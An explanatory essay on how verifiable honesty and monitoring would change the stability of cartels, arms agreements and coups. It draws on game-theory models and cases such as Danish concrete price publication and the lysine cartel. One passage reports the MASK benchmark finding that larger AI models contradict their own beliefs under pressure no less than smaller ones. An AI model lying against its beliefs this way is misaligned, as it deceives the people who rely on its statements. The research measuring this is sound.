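# How verifiable honesty among powerful actors would change collusion and cartel stability

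## Four things that can be verified, and why they matter to agreements without a court

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to restrain competition at the expense of people outside the group. In the textbook case, firms that sell the same product agree to keep its price high, and their customers pay more. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many empirical studies and put the average life of a cartel at about five years. Many cartels broke up in less than a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and a few survived for decades.

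A cartel's survival depends partly on how much its members can find out about one another. A firm that has promised to hold its price can cheat, which means breaking the agreement for private gain, by secretly offering a customer a discount. The other members have to rely on its word, gossip and perhaps an audit. Verifiable honesty would replace this guesswork by letting others check cheaply and reliably whether a party's statement matches what it did, knows, intends or is bound to do. Nobody has it in full, but accountants and spy satellites provide some of it, and AI systems that can read confidential records may provide more. This would also be useful to hostile states that want a treaty and to the allies of a dictator, because the parties to their agreements can also cheat without the others knowing.

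### Agreements that no court enforces

In most Western countries, cartel members cannot sue a member who undercuts the agreed price. These countries refuse to enforce such agreements and have often prosecuted them as criminal conspiracies, as Green (1983) noted in *Economics of the Arms Race*, so the members must do their own policing. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, built an account of cartels on the idea that an agreement will not hold unless somebody enforces it, because a member that can break it in secret earns more by doing so.

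Rival states are in a similar position. World military spending in 2016 was $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of the world's output, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), and two rivals might both prefer to spend less on weapons. But each would do better still if it armed in secret while the other kept its promise, and no higher authority can make either comply.

Coup plotters face a harsher version of this problem. They all gain if the plot succeeds, but any of them can stay home on the day, then claim a share if the others win or deny everything if they lose. Any of them can also inform the ruler and collect a reward. Their agreement about what happens afterwards is no more secure. A dictator usually needs allies and promises them a share of power, but, as Boix and Svolik (2009) point out, no independent authority can guarantee that the ruler will divide the spoils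 as agreed.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. In each period, say a month, each firm either charges the agreed high price or cuts its price.

| | B keeps the price high | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the price high** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A loses 10, B earns 100 |
| **A cuts its price** | A earns 100, B loses 10 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

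The numbers are invented, but they reflect how undercutting works. A firm that prices slightly below its rival takes nearly all the customers at nearly the full cartel price, so it earns roughly the total profit the two would have shared. The rival still has costs to pay but makes few sales.

Suppose the firms meet only once. If B keeps its price high, A earns 50 by doing the same and 100 by cutting its price. If B cuts, A loses 10 by keeping its price high and earns 0 by cutting. Cutting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both cut, and both earn nothing, although they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

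Better information about the other side does not help here. If A could see with certainty that B was about to keep its price high, A would learn only that it could earn 100 by cheating. Honesty can hold an agreement together only if it changes what cheating earns or removes the chance to cheat.

The table fits states if "keep the price high" becomes "stay disarmed" and "cut" becomes "arm in secret". Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, lists arms levels and competition for allies among the subjects that scholars have treated as Prisoner's Dilemmas. But *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is usually an inadequate model of conflict between states. The payoffs may also not be fixed. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, treats arms as bargaining power in disputes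 as well as protection, and finds a feedback loop in which money spent on deterring an attack makes peace worth less to the state that spends it. The two-firm example isolates the temptation to cheat and omits this loop, along with much else.

### Repetition and patience

Most firms compete with each other repeatedly, which can give them a reason not to cheat. Suppose each firm keeps its price high until the other cheats, then competes permanently. A firm that cheats earns 100 instead of 50 in that period, but loses the 50 it would have earned in every later period.

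Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the firm cares about later periods. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit received next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient firms. With a δ of 0.9, the 50 lost next month is worth 45 today and the 50 lost the month after is worth 40.5, so two months of lost profit outweigh the gain from cheating. With a δ of 0.2, the same losses are worth 10 and 2, and all future losses together come to 12.5, which is less than the gain, so the firm cheats.

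Patience seems to matter outside the model too. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow's statistical study of how long cartels last, found that changes in individual firms' discount rates had a significant effect, while market interest rates did not. This is what one would expect if a firm short of cash is a dangerous partner even when market rates are low. The study also found that retaliation against suspected cheats made a cartel more likely to break up. A threat of punishment works best when nobody has to carry it out, since a price war also reduces the punishers' profits.

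Firms that expect to deal with each other for a long time can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. They must still agree on a price and on each member's share, and a high price attracts new competitors who aren't part of the agreement. In the Levenstein and Suslow review, entry by outsiders and bargaining problems ended more cartels than cheating did. Perfectly honest members would still face both problems, which limits how much verification can help a cartel. Verification may help coup plotters more. A coup happens once, so plotters may have no later chance to punish a traitor, and they need to know beforehand whether their partners will turn up.

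### With and without words

Collusion is coordination among rivals against outsiders' interests, and it can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, firms communicate directly, as when managers meet to set a price and perhaps divide up customers. In tacit collusion, each firm learns that its price cuts provoke cuts by its rivals, so it stops making them. Harrington, in *Detecting Cartels*, notes that antitrust practice is largely concerned with the explicit kind. Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, reports that most commentators support this focus and would ban only price rises that result from certain kinds of communication between firms. Kaplow compares this with a more direct rule, which would cover any coordinated price rise that authorities can detect and punish effectively.

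States also coordinate without words. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* describes how one state tries to shape another's choices by communicating mainly through its actions. A government might decide not to build a weapon and wait to see whether its rival does the same.

The distinction between tacit and explicit collusion limits what can be verified. A tacit understanding contains no promise and often no statement, so there is nothing to test for sincerity unless someone asks questions. But better information about what the other side did would help a tacit arrangement as much as an explicit one.

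### Conduct, reports, intentions and commitments

"Verification" covers at least four different things.

| What others can check | Business example | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified conduct:** what a party did | A firm sees the prices its rival's customers really paid | Inspectors count the missiles at a base |
| **Verified reports:** whether a party's account matches what it knows | A firm states its monthly sales, and an auditor compares the figure with its books | A state declares its stock of warheads, and inspectors compare the declaration with factory records |
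| **Verified intentions:** what a party now plans to do, which it may still change | A sales director passes a dependable lie detector test when promising to hold the price next quarter | A defence minister passes the same test when denying any plan to attack |
| **Verified commitments:** a rule that fixes a party's future action and that it cannot change | A firm hands its pricing to a program that it cannot alter for a year, and proves to its rival what the program will do | A state proves that its launchers will not fire during a ceasefire and that nobody on its side can override the block |

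Conduct and reports both concern the past or present, and in practice they overlap. Coe and Vaynman list inspectors, overhead surveillance and voluntary reports as ways a state can open itself to monitoring. A satellite can photograph a missile site without any statement from the government that owns it. A report can cover things that are hard to observe from outside, such as a firm's costs or the contents of a warehouse nobody has visited, but then someone has to establish that the report is honest.

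A check also verifies only what it is designed to measure. Green cites economists who argued that SALT I, the 1972 agreement limiting the numbers of certain American and Soviet strategic weapons, may have sped up the race to improve their quality. An accurate missile count would not have shown whether the missiles were getting better.

Intentions and commitments both concern the future, but only a commitment prevents a firm from changing its mind, as the two-firm example shows. Suppose the firms meet once and A proves that it sincerely intends to keep its price high. A can still cut its price and earn 100, and B, knowing this, has reason to cut first. Now suppose A proves that it has bound itself to a rule to keep its price high if B has adopted the same rule and to cut it otherwise. B can adopt the rule and earn 50, or refuse and earn at most 0. Cheating is now unprofitable even though the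 firms meet only once, so cooperation doesn't depend on how much they value future profits.

Real commitments seldom meet that standard. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China over advanced AI. Each side could destroy computing hardware that the other had built since the deal began, for example by using kill switches it controlled. Either government could still leave the deal, but it would lose much of what it hoped to gain by leaving, so the arrangement comes close to a verified commitment.

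### Honest, correct and dependable

Honesty means saying what one believes, so an honest statement can still be false, and an honest person can still fail to do what they said they would. The economist David Friedman gives the example of a buyer dealing with a supplier. With a perfect lie detector, the buyer could learn whether the supplier believed his own claims about the quality of his goods and his reliability, but not whether those claims were true.

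The gap matters most in large organisations. Stigler observed that a firm caught cutting prices will claim innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate. A lie detector would expose a manager who ordered the discount and denied it, but would clear one who had taken care never to ask what the sales staff were doing. Friedman adds that such a device would favour people who can convince themselves of a convenient belief, and suspects that politicians would benefit most.

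Honesty and accuracy can also be measured separately in AI systems. Many earlier tests confused the two, but the MASK benchmark, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The larger models tested were more accurate but no more honest.

### Who gets to check

An auditor's finding can have opposite effects depending on who receives it. Suppose a firm can use an audit to prove that it has charged the cartel price all year. If only the other members see the proof, it reassures them and makes the cartel more stable. If a competition authority can demand the proof, the firm has documented its own offence. If the public sees it, customers learn that they have been overpaying and may complain or look for another seller.

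Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes two designs that differ in whether anyone outside the arrangement learns the result. In one, two willing organisations hire an AI auditor, which examines one side's confidential data, answers the agreed questions for both and then deletes the data. In the other, an AI system working on behalf of an oversight body compares an institution's internal records with its public claims. The analysis of records may be much the same in both.

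Openness to the public can also help a cartel. Many governments buy through sealed bids and later open them in public, with each bidder's name and price, which guards against favouritism. Stigler called this practice the ideal instrument for detecting price-cutting, because each cartel member can see at once whether another has undercut the agreed bid. He predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who report prices fully and correctly.

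### The same tool for treaties and cartels

Much of the hope people place in lie detection and monitoring rests on the idea that deception prevents cooperation. An essay in the online magazine Edge calls deception the chief enemy of cooperation, perhaps even more than violence. Proposals for AI treaties contain a more specific version of this hope. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development, and they make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

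But price-fixing and coups are also forms of cooperation. A tool that let two states prove they had disarmed, without exposing their other secrets, could also let two firms prove they had kept their prices up. Green pointed out in 1983 that people generally lose as consumers when firms cooperate, but could gain as human beings when nuclear superpowers do. The two-firm table can't be used to distinguish these cases because it includes only what the parties earn, and omits the effects on outsiders, the people who are affected by the agreement but are not parties to it.

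Forethought acknowledges that confidential coordination tools could be used for price-setting, crime rings and coup plots. It still expects that developing some versions sooner would do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such abuses, and partly because it thinks somebody will build them anyway. The first reason is open to doubt. Three firms that want to fix a price already know one another and have a lot at stake, while their customers may number in the millions and each lose only a little.

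## Verified conduct: how monitoring changes the incentive to cheat

The threat of a price war deters a firm from cheating only if its rival is likely to find out. In the two-firm example, cheating is easy to detect because a firm whose rival undercuts it loses 10 when it expected to earn 50. Real sales are less regular, so a bad month could mean that a rival gave secret discounts or that a large customer postponed an order. If the figures in the example are averages, and chance can make any month better or worse, a loss no longer proves that anybody cheated. The firms then need other evidence of each other's conduct, such as an audit of invoices. The better that evidence is, the less patient they have to be for their agreement to hold.

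### Catching cheats

Suppose first that a perfect check shows both firms at the end of each month whether either cheated, and that, as before, cheating leads to a permanent price war. Let V, the value of membership, be the present value of an honest firm's 50 a month, which is 50/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 100 once and nothing afterwards, so honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if V is at least 100, which requires a δ of at least 1/2.

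Now suppose the check catches a cheat only with probability q, the detection rate. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and the cheat still has a membership worth V from the next month on. Honesty pays if

V ≥ 100 + δ(1 − q)V

Replacing V with 50/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

When q is 1, the firms need a δ of at least 1/2, as before. They need at least 0.63 when q is 0.6, and at least 0.91 when q is 0.1. When q is 0, no firm is patient enough to sustain collusion.

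Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive a version that works for other payoffs, in which δ must be at least T/(T + qD). T, the temptation, is the extra profit from one month of cheating, and D, the deterrence, is the monthly profit that a price war destroys. In the two-firm example, both are 50.

### False alarms

A check can also raise the alarm in a month when both firms were honest. Let f, the false alarm rate, be the chance of this. The firms can't tell a false alarm from a real one, so it starts the same price war. An honest firm now keeps its membership into the next month only with probability 1 − f, which reduces V to 50/(1 − δ(1 − f)). Putting this into the same comparison gives

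δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f)

| Detection rate (q) | False alarm rate (f) | Lowest δ that holds the cartel together | Value of membership at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.63 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 263 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 179 |

At a detection rate of 0.6, cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to zero lowers the required δ from 0.71 to 0.63. It also raises the value of membership from about 263 to 500 for firms with a δ of 0.9, which would have been honest anyway. Catching more cheats doesn't raise these firms' profits, because they never cheat. A cartel of patient firms therefore gains more from a check that prevents false alarms than from one that detects more cheating.

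In this example, one percentage point of false alarms harms the agreement as much as two points of missed detection, because a cheat earns twice as much as an honest firm. If f is at least half of q, the agreement fails however patient the firms are. A cartel can therefore become less stable by acting on weaker evidence. In the last row of the table, doing so catches a few more cheats but doubles the false alarms, so the firms need more patience than before.

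### More members and slower checks

If n firms share the same total profit of 100, each gets 100/n by being honest and can still take roughly 100 by cheating. Without false alarms, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q)

At a detection rate of 0.6, five firms need a δ of at least 0.87 to sustain collusion, and ten need at least 0.94. Each extra member makes cheating more tempting and leaves every firm with a smaller share to lose.

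Delay also helps a cheat. Suppose detection is certain but the others react only after L months, where L = 1 is the case with no extra delay. The cheat earns 100 a month for L months, and the condition is

δ^L ≥ (n − 1)/n

For two firms, a three-month lag raises the required monthly δ from 0.5 to 0.79, and a one-year lag raises it to 0.94. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that large, infrequent orders have a similar effect, because firms must wait longer for the next chance to punish a cheat.

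These thresholds are less demanding than they look. A firm that discounts the future by 1% a month has a monthly δ of 0.99, and a cartel of four such firms could stay stable even if cheating took more than two years to detect. By this reckoning, late but certain detection is a serious problem mainly for firms that badly need cash or doubt that the market will last.

### Telling a cheat from bad luck

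In practice, q and f depend on how much evidence the firms have. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares their problem to a game of dice. A player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may be unlucky, since this happens by chance about one time in twelve. A player who loses 400 rounds in 1,000 at the same game can be sure the die is unfair.

Stigler applied this reasoning to customers. A secret discount is pointless unless it wins business, so a firm can look for cheating by watching how buyers move between sellers. Suppose two sellers have 20 regular buyers between them, and each buyer has a 95% chance of staying with its usual supplier. Stigler calculated that one seller could use secret discounts to raise its sales by about 7% before the other became suspicious. With 400 buyers it could gain only 1.5%, because chance movements largely cancel out. Cheating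 is easier to hide when buyers are less loyal. With 20 buyers and an 80% chance of staying, the undetected gain is nearly 13%.

These figures depend on how readily firms become suspicious. In Stigler's version with several sellers, a firm suspects a rival when it has lost unusually many customers and that rival has gained unusually many. Stigler put the probability of both happening by chance at about 10%, so firms would often suspect innocent rivals.

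Customers may also reveal discounts to rival firms. If each buyer who gets a discount has a 1% chance of doing so, a firm that gives discounts to 100 buyers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that firms would cheat mainly to win a few large buyers, and that collusion would often work against small buyers even where it failed against large ones.

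Verified conduct would replace most of this detective work, because a firm that can see the prices its rival actually charged doesn't need to guess from its own lost sales. Some cartels have inspected their members' accounts, but Stigler thought that even these inspections gave limited assurance, and that nothing could fully replace learning from buyers what they had paid.

### Price wars that nobody caused

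Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel can have repeated price wars even if no member ever cheats. In their model, firms sell identical goods and keep the price high by limiting output. They cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which falls if somebody overproduces but also if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, they all produce at competitive levels for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

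A firm that overproduced would earn more now but would also make a price war more likely. The firms choose their output levels so that these effects cancel out and no firm gains by cheating. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to cheat, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it.

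In the two-firm example, with a δ of 0.9, a detection rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, a four-month price war is enough to deter cheating, while a three-month one is slightly too short. With four-month wars, membership is worth about 382, well above the 263 under permanent wars but almost a quarter below the 500 that the firms would get without false alarms.

Green and Porter considered the American rail freight industry of the 1880s a good match for their model. With numbers close to Porter's separate estimates for that industry, a price war would break out about once a year and last ten weeks. In the model, these price wars are part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing, and some had argued that governments need not intervene in markets that had them. Real cartels may recover less smoothly, since Levenstein and Suslow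 found that retaliation made a break-up more likely. In either case, members who could prove that they had kept to the agreement would have no need to start a price war when demand fell.

### Why better public information cannot hurt a cartel

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a more general result for long-term relationships in which the players see an imperfect signal of past conduct, such as a market price. If the signal becomes more accurate, the players can sustain every outcome they could before, as well as some new ones.

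Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that a more accurate signal can't leave firms with fewer options if they all see it, because they can always agree to act as if it were noisier. Two firms with a perfect check could imitate the third row of the table by drawing lots, so that they ignored 40% of cheats and started a price war after 10% of honest months, though they would have no reason to do so.

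A new signal counts as more accurate here only if adding random noise to it would produce a signal equivalent to the old one. Acting on weaker suspicions, as in the last row of the table, doesn't make the signal more accurate. The argument also requires all the firms to see the same signal, because a firm with private information may be able to tell when cheating would be most profitable, and nobody can make it ignore what it knows. The theorem establishes only that the firms could keep prices at least as high as before if they managed to agree, not that prices will rise.

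### Danish concrete

Governments have unintentionally tested some of this by publishing prices to help customers. In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete had rigid public list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. Denmark's competition authority, the Competition Council, hoped that buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others were paying. In April 1994 it began publishing each plant's invoice prices for two grades of concrete, covering 18 plants in three regions.

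Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices of the two grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. The change was clearest around Aarhus, the country's second largest city, where a few plants served nearly the whole market. Prices there rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. At first, the four plants' prices differed from their average by as much as 30%. By the end of the period, they were within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

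A building boom probably didn't cause the price increase. Danish concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. In 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much, as one would expect if publication caused the increase.

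The evidence is still thin. Albaek and colleagues had only seven rounds of data, and no prices from before 1994 or from regions the Council had left out. But they cite two studies of American railways, which found that freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of their contracts.

The Council's figures provided far from perfect monitoring, since they covered one month in each quarter and came out about three months late. But the industry's trade association had no comparable figures, and Albaek and colleagues doubt it could have produced credible ones, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. The Council stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

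### Petrol in Chile and Germany

Chile provides a better test, because the government introduced disclosure in stages. From March 2012, petrol stations in the Santiago region had to post their prices on a public website and update them within fifteen minutes of any change at the pump. Other regions joined month by month until July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares places that had joined with those that had not. Stations' margins, roughly the pump price minus the wholesale price and tax, rose by 9% on average.

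The effect varied widely between neighbourhoods. Luco used data from a smartphone app showing where people were when they looked up petrol prices. Margins rose most where few people searched, and rose less or in some places fell where many did. The areas with more searching also had higher incomes, so the policy probably cost poorer drivers the most.

In Germany a similar policy seems to have lowered prices. The Federal Cartel Office set up a unit that collects petrol station prices nationwide and makes them available to drivers. Horvath, in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, studied 6,834 stations and found that margins fell by 1–2 cents per litre. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, found that prices fell more for the fuel whose buyers had been less well informed beforehand. They also found that the effect shrank over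 time, but that local campaigns telling drivers about the data strengthened it again.

Not all the estimates agree. A comparison across 27 European countries found that German petrol and diesel prices had risen. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found that prices fell in Germany, did not change notably in France, and fell at first in Austria but eventually rose.

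### Why the results differ

Published prices make it easier for sellers to watch one another, which makes cheating riskier. They also make it easier for customers to find the cheapest seller, so a price cut attracts more buyers and cheating becomes more tempting. But this also makes price wars fiercer, which increases the punishment for cheating.

The two-firm example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose customers at first know little about prices, so that a firm that cheats earns only 70 and firms that compete still earn 30 each. Temptation and deterrence are both 20, and with perfect detection the firms need a δ of 1/2. If customers then become fully informed, the payoffs return to 100 and 0. Temptation and deterrence both rise to 50, so the required δ is still 1/2, but the firms' earnings without collusion fall from 30 to 0. Customers who use the data therefore benefit most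 where firms were already competing. If customers ignore the data, they get no benefit to offset easier collusion.

The effect of publishing prices also depends on what the sellers already knew and how many of them there are. Petrol stations usually display their prices on large signs, so neighbouring stations can read them without a website. The Danish concrete firms had kept their discounts secret, and could hardly have learned each other's without publication. Overgaard and Møllgaard suggest that with only two to five firms, making prices fully visible to customers may not be the best way to prevent collusion.

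Firms may also need time to learn to coordinate using disclosed information. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities. According to research that Luco cites, they took twelve years to learn to coordinate through this system. A study that covers only the first year or two of a disclosure policy could therefore miss its most harmful effect.

Easier shopping doesn't guarantee lower prices either. In April 2026, Germany introduced a rule that lets petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* estimated that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents per litre, based on a 28-day window around the start of the rule. Because the rule also restricted when stations could raise prices, it was not a pure test of disclosure.

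Taking information away from sellers can also weaken competition. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found that competition weakened when one petrol retailer lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the others kept theirs. They argue that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices has in effect committed itself to its own.

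Overgaard and Møllgaard describe the ideal market for customers as one in which buyers know every price and sellers don't know what their rivals charge, though they doubt that any government could arrange this. A check whose results only the cartel's members see would do the reverse, helping them police one another while leaving their customers as ignorant as before. The effects of public price lists may therefore understate how much private verification could help a cartel.

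### What companies choose to reveal

Firms sometimes choose what their rivals can verify. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file important contracts with the financial regulator, but they can ask to black out sensitive details such as prices. *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2016) examines whether companies reveal more when secret price-fixing becomes riskier.

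One study used the spread of leniency laws, which offer immunity to a cartel member that provides crucial evidence against the others. When a foreign country passed such a law, American industries that traded heavily with it faced a greater risk of exposure than other industries. Between 1994 and 2012, firms in those industries became less likely to black out details in their contracts with customers. After Canada introduced its programme, for example, three American pharmaceutical companies stopped blacking out such details. Firms also became more willing to name their major customers and talked more about their products in calls with analysts.

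Bourveau and colleagues interpret this as a move from explicit to tacit collusion. They suggest that firms that could no longer safely meet in private made their conduct visible in documents that auditors check and for which managers are legally liable. The same firms revealed no more about their purchases and became vaguer about their competitive position, which is more useful to antitrust authorities than to rivals, so a general turn towards openness would not explain the pattern well. After the foreign laws passed, profits held up at firms that changed what they disclosed and fell at firms that did not. But nobody observed any collusion directly, and the firms that changed their disclosures may have differed from the others in ways that also protected their profits.

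## Verified reports: how cartels check what their members say

Many cartels depend on private reports from their members, which, unlike public filings, carry no legal liability and are often unaudited. Of the international cartels of the 1990s studied in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, 79% exchanged sales figures to catch cheating, and a third arranged payments between members.

### Why members lie

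Makers of industrial goods usually negotiate prices privately with each buyer, so their rivals don't see the price or the quantity sold. Cartels in such markets often give each member a sales quota and ask it to report its sales. A member that has exceeded its quota by secretly cutting prices has a reason to underreport them.

Members may also lie about their costs. A cartel earns the most if the firms with the lowest costs produce the most, so a firm that wants a larger share has a reason to understate its costs.

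Unverified reports can still be useful if lying is risky. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) shows how a cartel can get its members to report their sales honestly without checking the reports.

### Paying for every reported sale

Suppose two firms have costs of $10 a unit and charge $12 when they compete. Together they sell 100 units a month on average and never more than 120. Prices affect how customers divide between the firms but not how much they buy in total. Each month, each firm privately sets its price and sees its own sales, then reports those sales. It pays the other firm $3 for every unit it reports.

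Taking a sale from the other firm now costs $6, because the seller pays $3 and also gives up the $3 it would have received. Each firm therefore sets its price as if each unit cost it $16. With the same $2 mark-up as before, it charges $18 and has no reason to undercut. The payments cancel out on average, so each firm earns $8 a unit instead of $2. Each firm sells an average of 50 units a month, so it earns $300 a month more than it would by competing.

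This works only if the reports are honest, but a firm saves $3 for every sale it hides. Harrington and Skrzypacz's solution is to make the cartel more likely to collapse the further the reported total falls below 120. After the firms report, they in effect draw lots to decide whether to carry on colluding or return to competition permanently.

With a monthly δ of 0.99, collusion is worth about $24,000 to each firm, so each hidden unit has to raise the chance of collapse by only about 0.013 percentage points to cancel the $3 saved by hiding it. Exaggerating sales is also unprofitable, because the firm then owes the other firm more, and a reported total above 120, which honest reports could never produce, makes collapse much more likely.

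Honest firms also bear this risk, because they cannot prove that a low total is due to weak demand. In this example, the chance of collapse averages 0.25% a month, which reduces the value of collusion by a fifth, from $30,000 to $24,000. More patient firms can use a smaller threat, but they also lose more if the cartel collapses, so the reduction is still a fifth. Perfect verification would make the threat unnecessary and prevent this loss.

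The loss grows with the number of firms, n. If M is the highest possible total demand and μ is the average, and firms add a fixed mark-up to their costs as above, the model implies that

share of the gain lost = (n − 1)(M − μ)/μ

With the same demand, three firms would lose 40% of the gain from collusion, five would lose 80%, and six could not collude this way. Each member of a larger cartel has less to lose from a collapse and saves slightly more by hiding a sale, so the threat has to be stronger. Verified reports are therefore worth most to large cartels.

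Harrington and Skrzypacz think demand in many cartelised markets is steady enough for their scheme to work. Most cartels sell commodities, and firms can allow for changes in demand they see coming. But Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that real cartels discuss what would make them collapse, and assume members understand that an implausible report would put the agreement at risk.

### Checking the total

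False reports largely stop being a problem if the firms know how much the whole market bought, because a false report would make their figures add up to the wrong total. They would not know who had lied, but they could deter lying by threatening to punish everyone. One reliable figure for the industry could therefore replace an audit of every firm. The cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, did something similar by comparing members' reports with the export figures those members had given their governments.

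An accurate sales total can also reveal secret price cuts. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, studied firms that see only their own sales, which vary too much from month to month to show whether a rival has cheated. If a trade association publishes the firms' accurate total sales, they can earn nearly as much as a monopoly would. A price cut that attracts new customers raises the total, but chance movements of customers between firms don't affect it. If the total is unexpectedly high, the firms can start a price war even though they don't know who cut prices.

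This argument conflicts with the usual view among competition authorities that exchanging totals is much less harmful than exchanging individual firms' figures. But it depends on a price cut bringing new customers into the market. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that some cartelised products, such as food additives, make up a tiny part of their buyers' costs, so total demand hardly responds to the price. A cheat in such a market mainly takes sales from other members and leaves the total almost unchanged.

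Awaya and Krishna assume that the published total is accurate, perhaps because someone has audited it. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that in Awaya and Krishna's earlier model, from 2016, communication between firms makes up for poor monitoring. Unverified reports can do this if firms' sales tend to rise and fall together while they charge the same price. An honest firm can then use its own sales to predict roughly what the others will report. A firm that has secretly cut its price has unusual sales, which make the others' reports harder to predict, so it may struggle to invent a number that fits.

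### Scorecards and Swiss auditors

The payments in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model resemble those of real cartels. In the early 1990s the world's five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on prices and sales quotas. Each company reported its monthly sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest producer, who compiled them into "scorecards" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from companies that fell short of theirs. These purchases attracted little suspicion because lysine producers often bought from one another anyway.

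Some members lied. Cheil, the smallest, later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecards, falsified its own entries by hiding 3,500 tons, almost 5% of its worldwide quota for 1992, from the cartel's auditors. One internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." The cartel was still largely successful.

The five main producers of citric acid had a similar system. They reported monthly to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, which added its own figure after seeing everyone else's. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports. Members that had sold too much in one year had to buy from the others in the next, and production stayed very close to the plan. The auditors may have helped, but members of some unaudited cartels also reported honestly. For example, makers of carbonless paper exchanged figures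 that European investigators later checked against real sales and found accurate.

Harrington and Skrzypacz say that independent audits were unusual, and they know of no documented case in a purely American cartel. An auditor also has to establish that a firm's sales records are complete as well as genuine, which is difficult because no document proves that the firm made no other sales. The firm can show the auditor some of its invoices and withhold the rest.

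### A consultancy for cartels

AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, sold many of the services that such cartels need. It managed industry associations, collected and processed market data, and audited companies' figures at their premises. Between 1993 and 2000 it worked for two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It organised and attended meetings, supplied the producers with sales data, offered to mediate when they quarrelled, and encouraged them to compromise.

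The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each cartel. The company appealed, arguing that the ban on anticompetitive agreements applied only to the producers, because AC-Treuhand did not sell heat stabilisers or restrict its own business. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a consultancy is liable if it actively and knowingly helps a cartel to operate.

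The fines may not have been much of a deterrent, since they came to about 0.2% of the €173 million total reported in European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015). But an outside auditor is another witness who can describe the cartel to investigators, and investigators discovered these cartels because a member informed on them.

### Suspicion and evidence at the Sugar Institute

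In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Louis Placé, a vice president of the McCahan sugar refinery in Philadelphia, wrote over 500 pages of notes about its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. The notes record how the firms dealt with suspected cheating. They are very candid, and only about six of his colleagues saw them.

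The Institute required refiners to announce their prices openly and charge every customer the same, but it did not set prices or quotas. It also banned practices that could disguise a discount. A refiner could, for example, sell good sugar cheaply by calling it water-damaged, so members had to report the details of every sale of damaged sugar. The refiners' mark-up as a share of their list price more than doubled after the Institute was founded, compared with the preceding three years.

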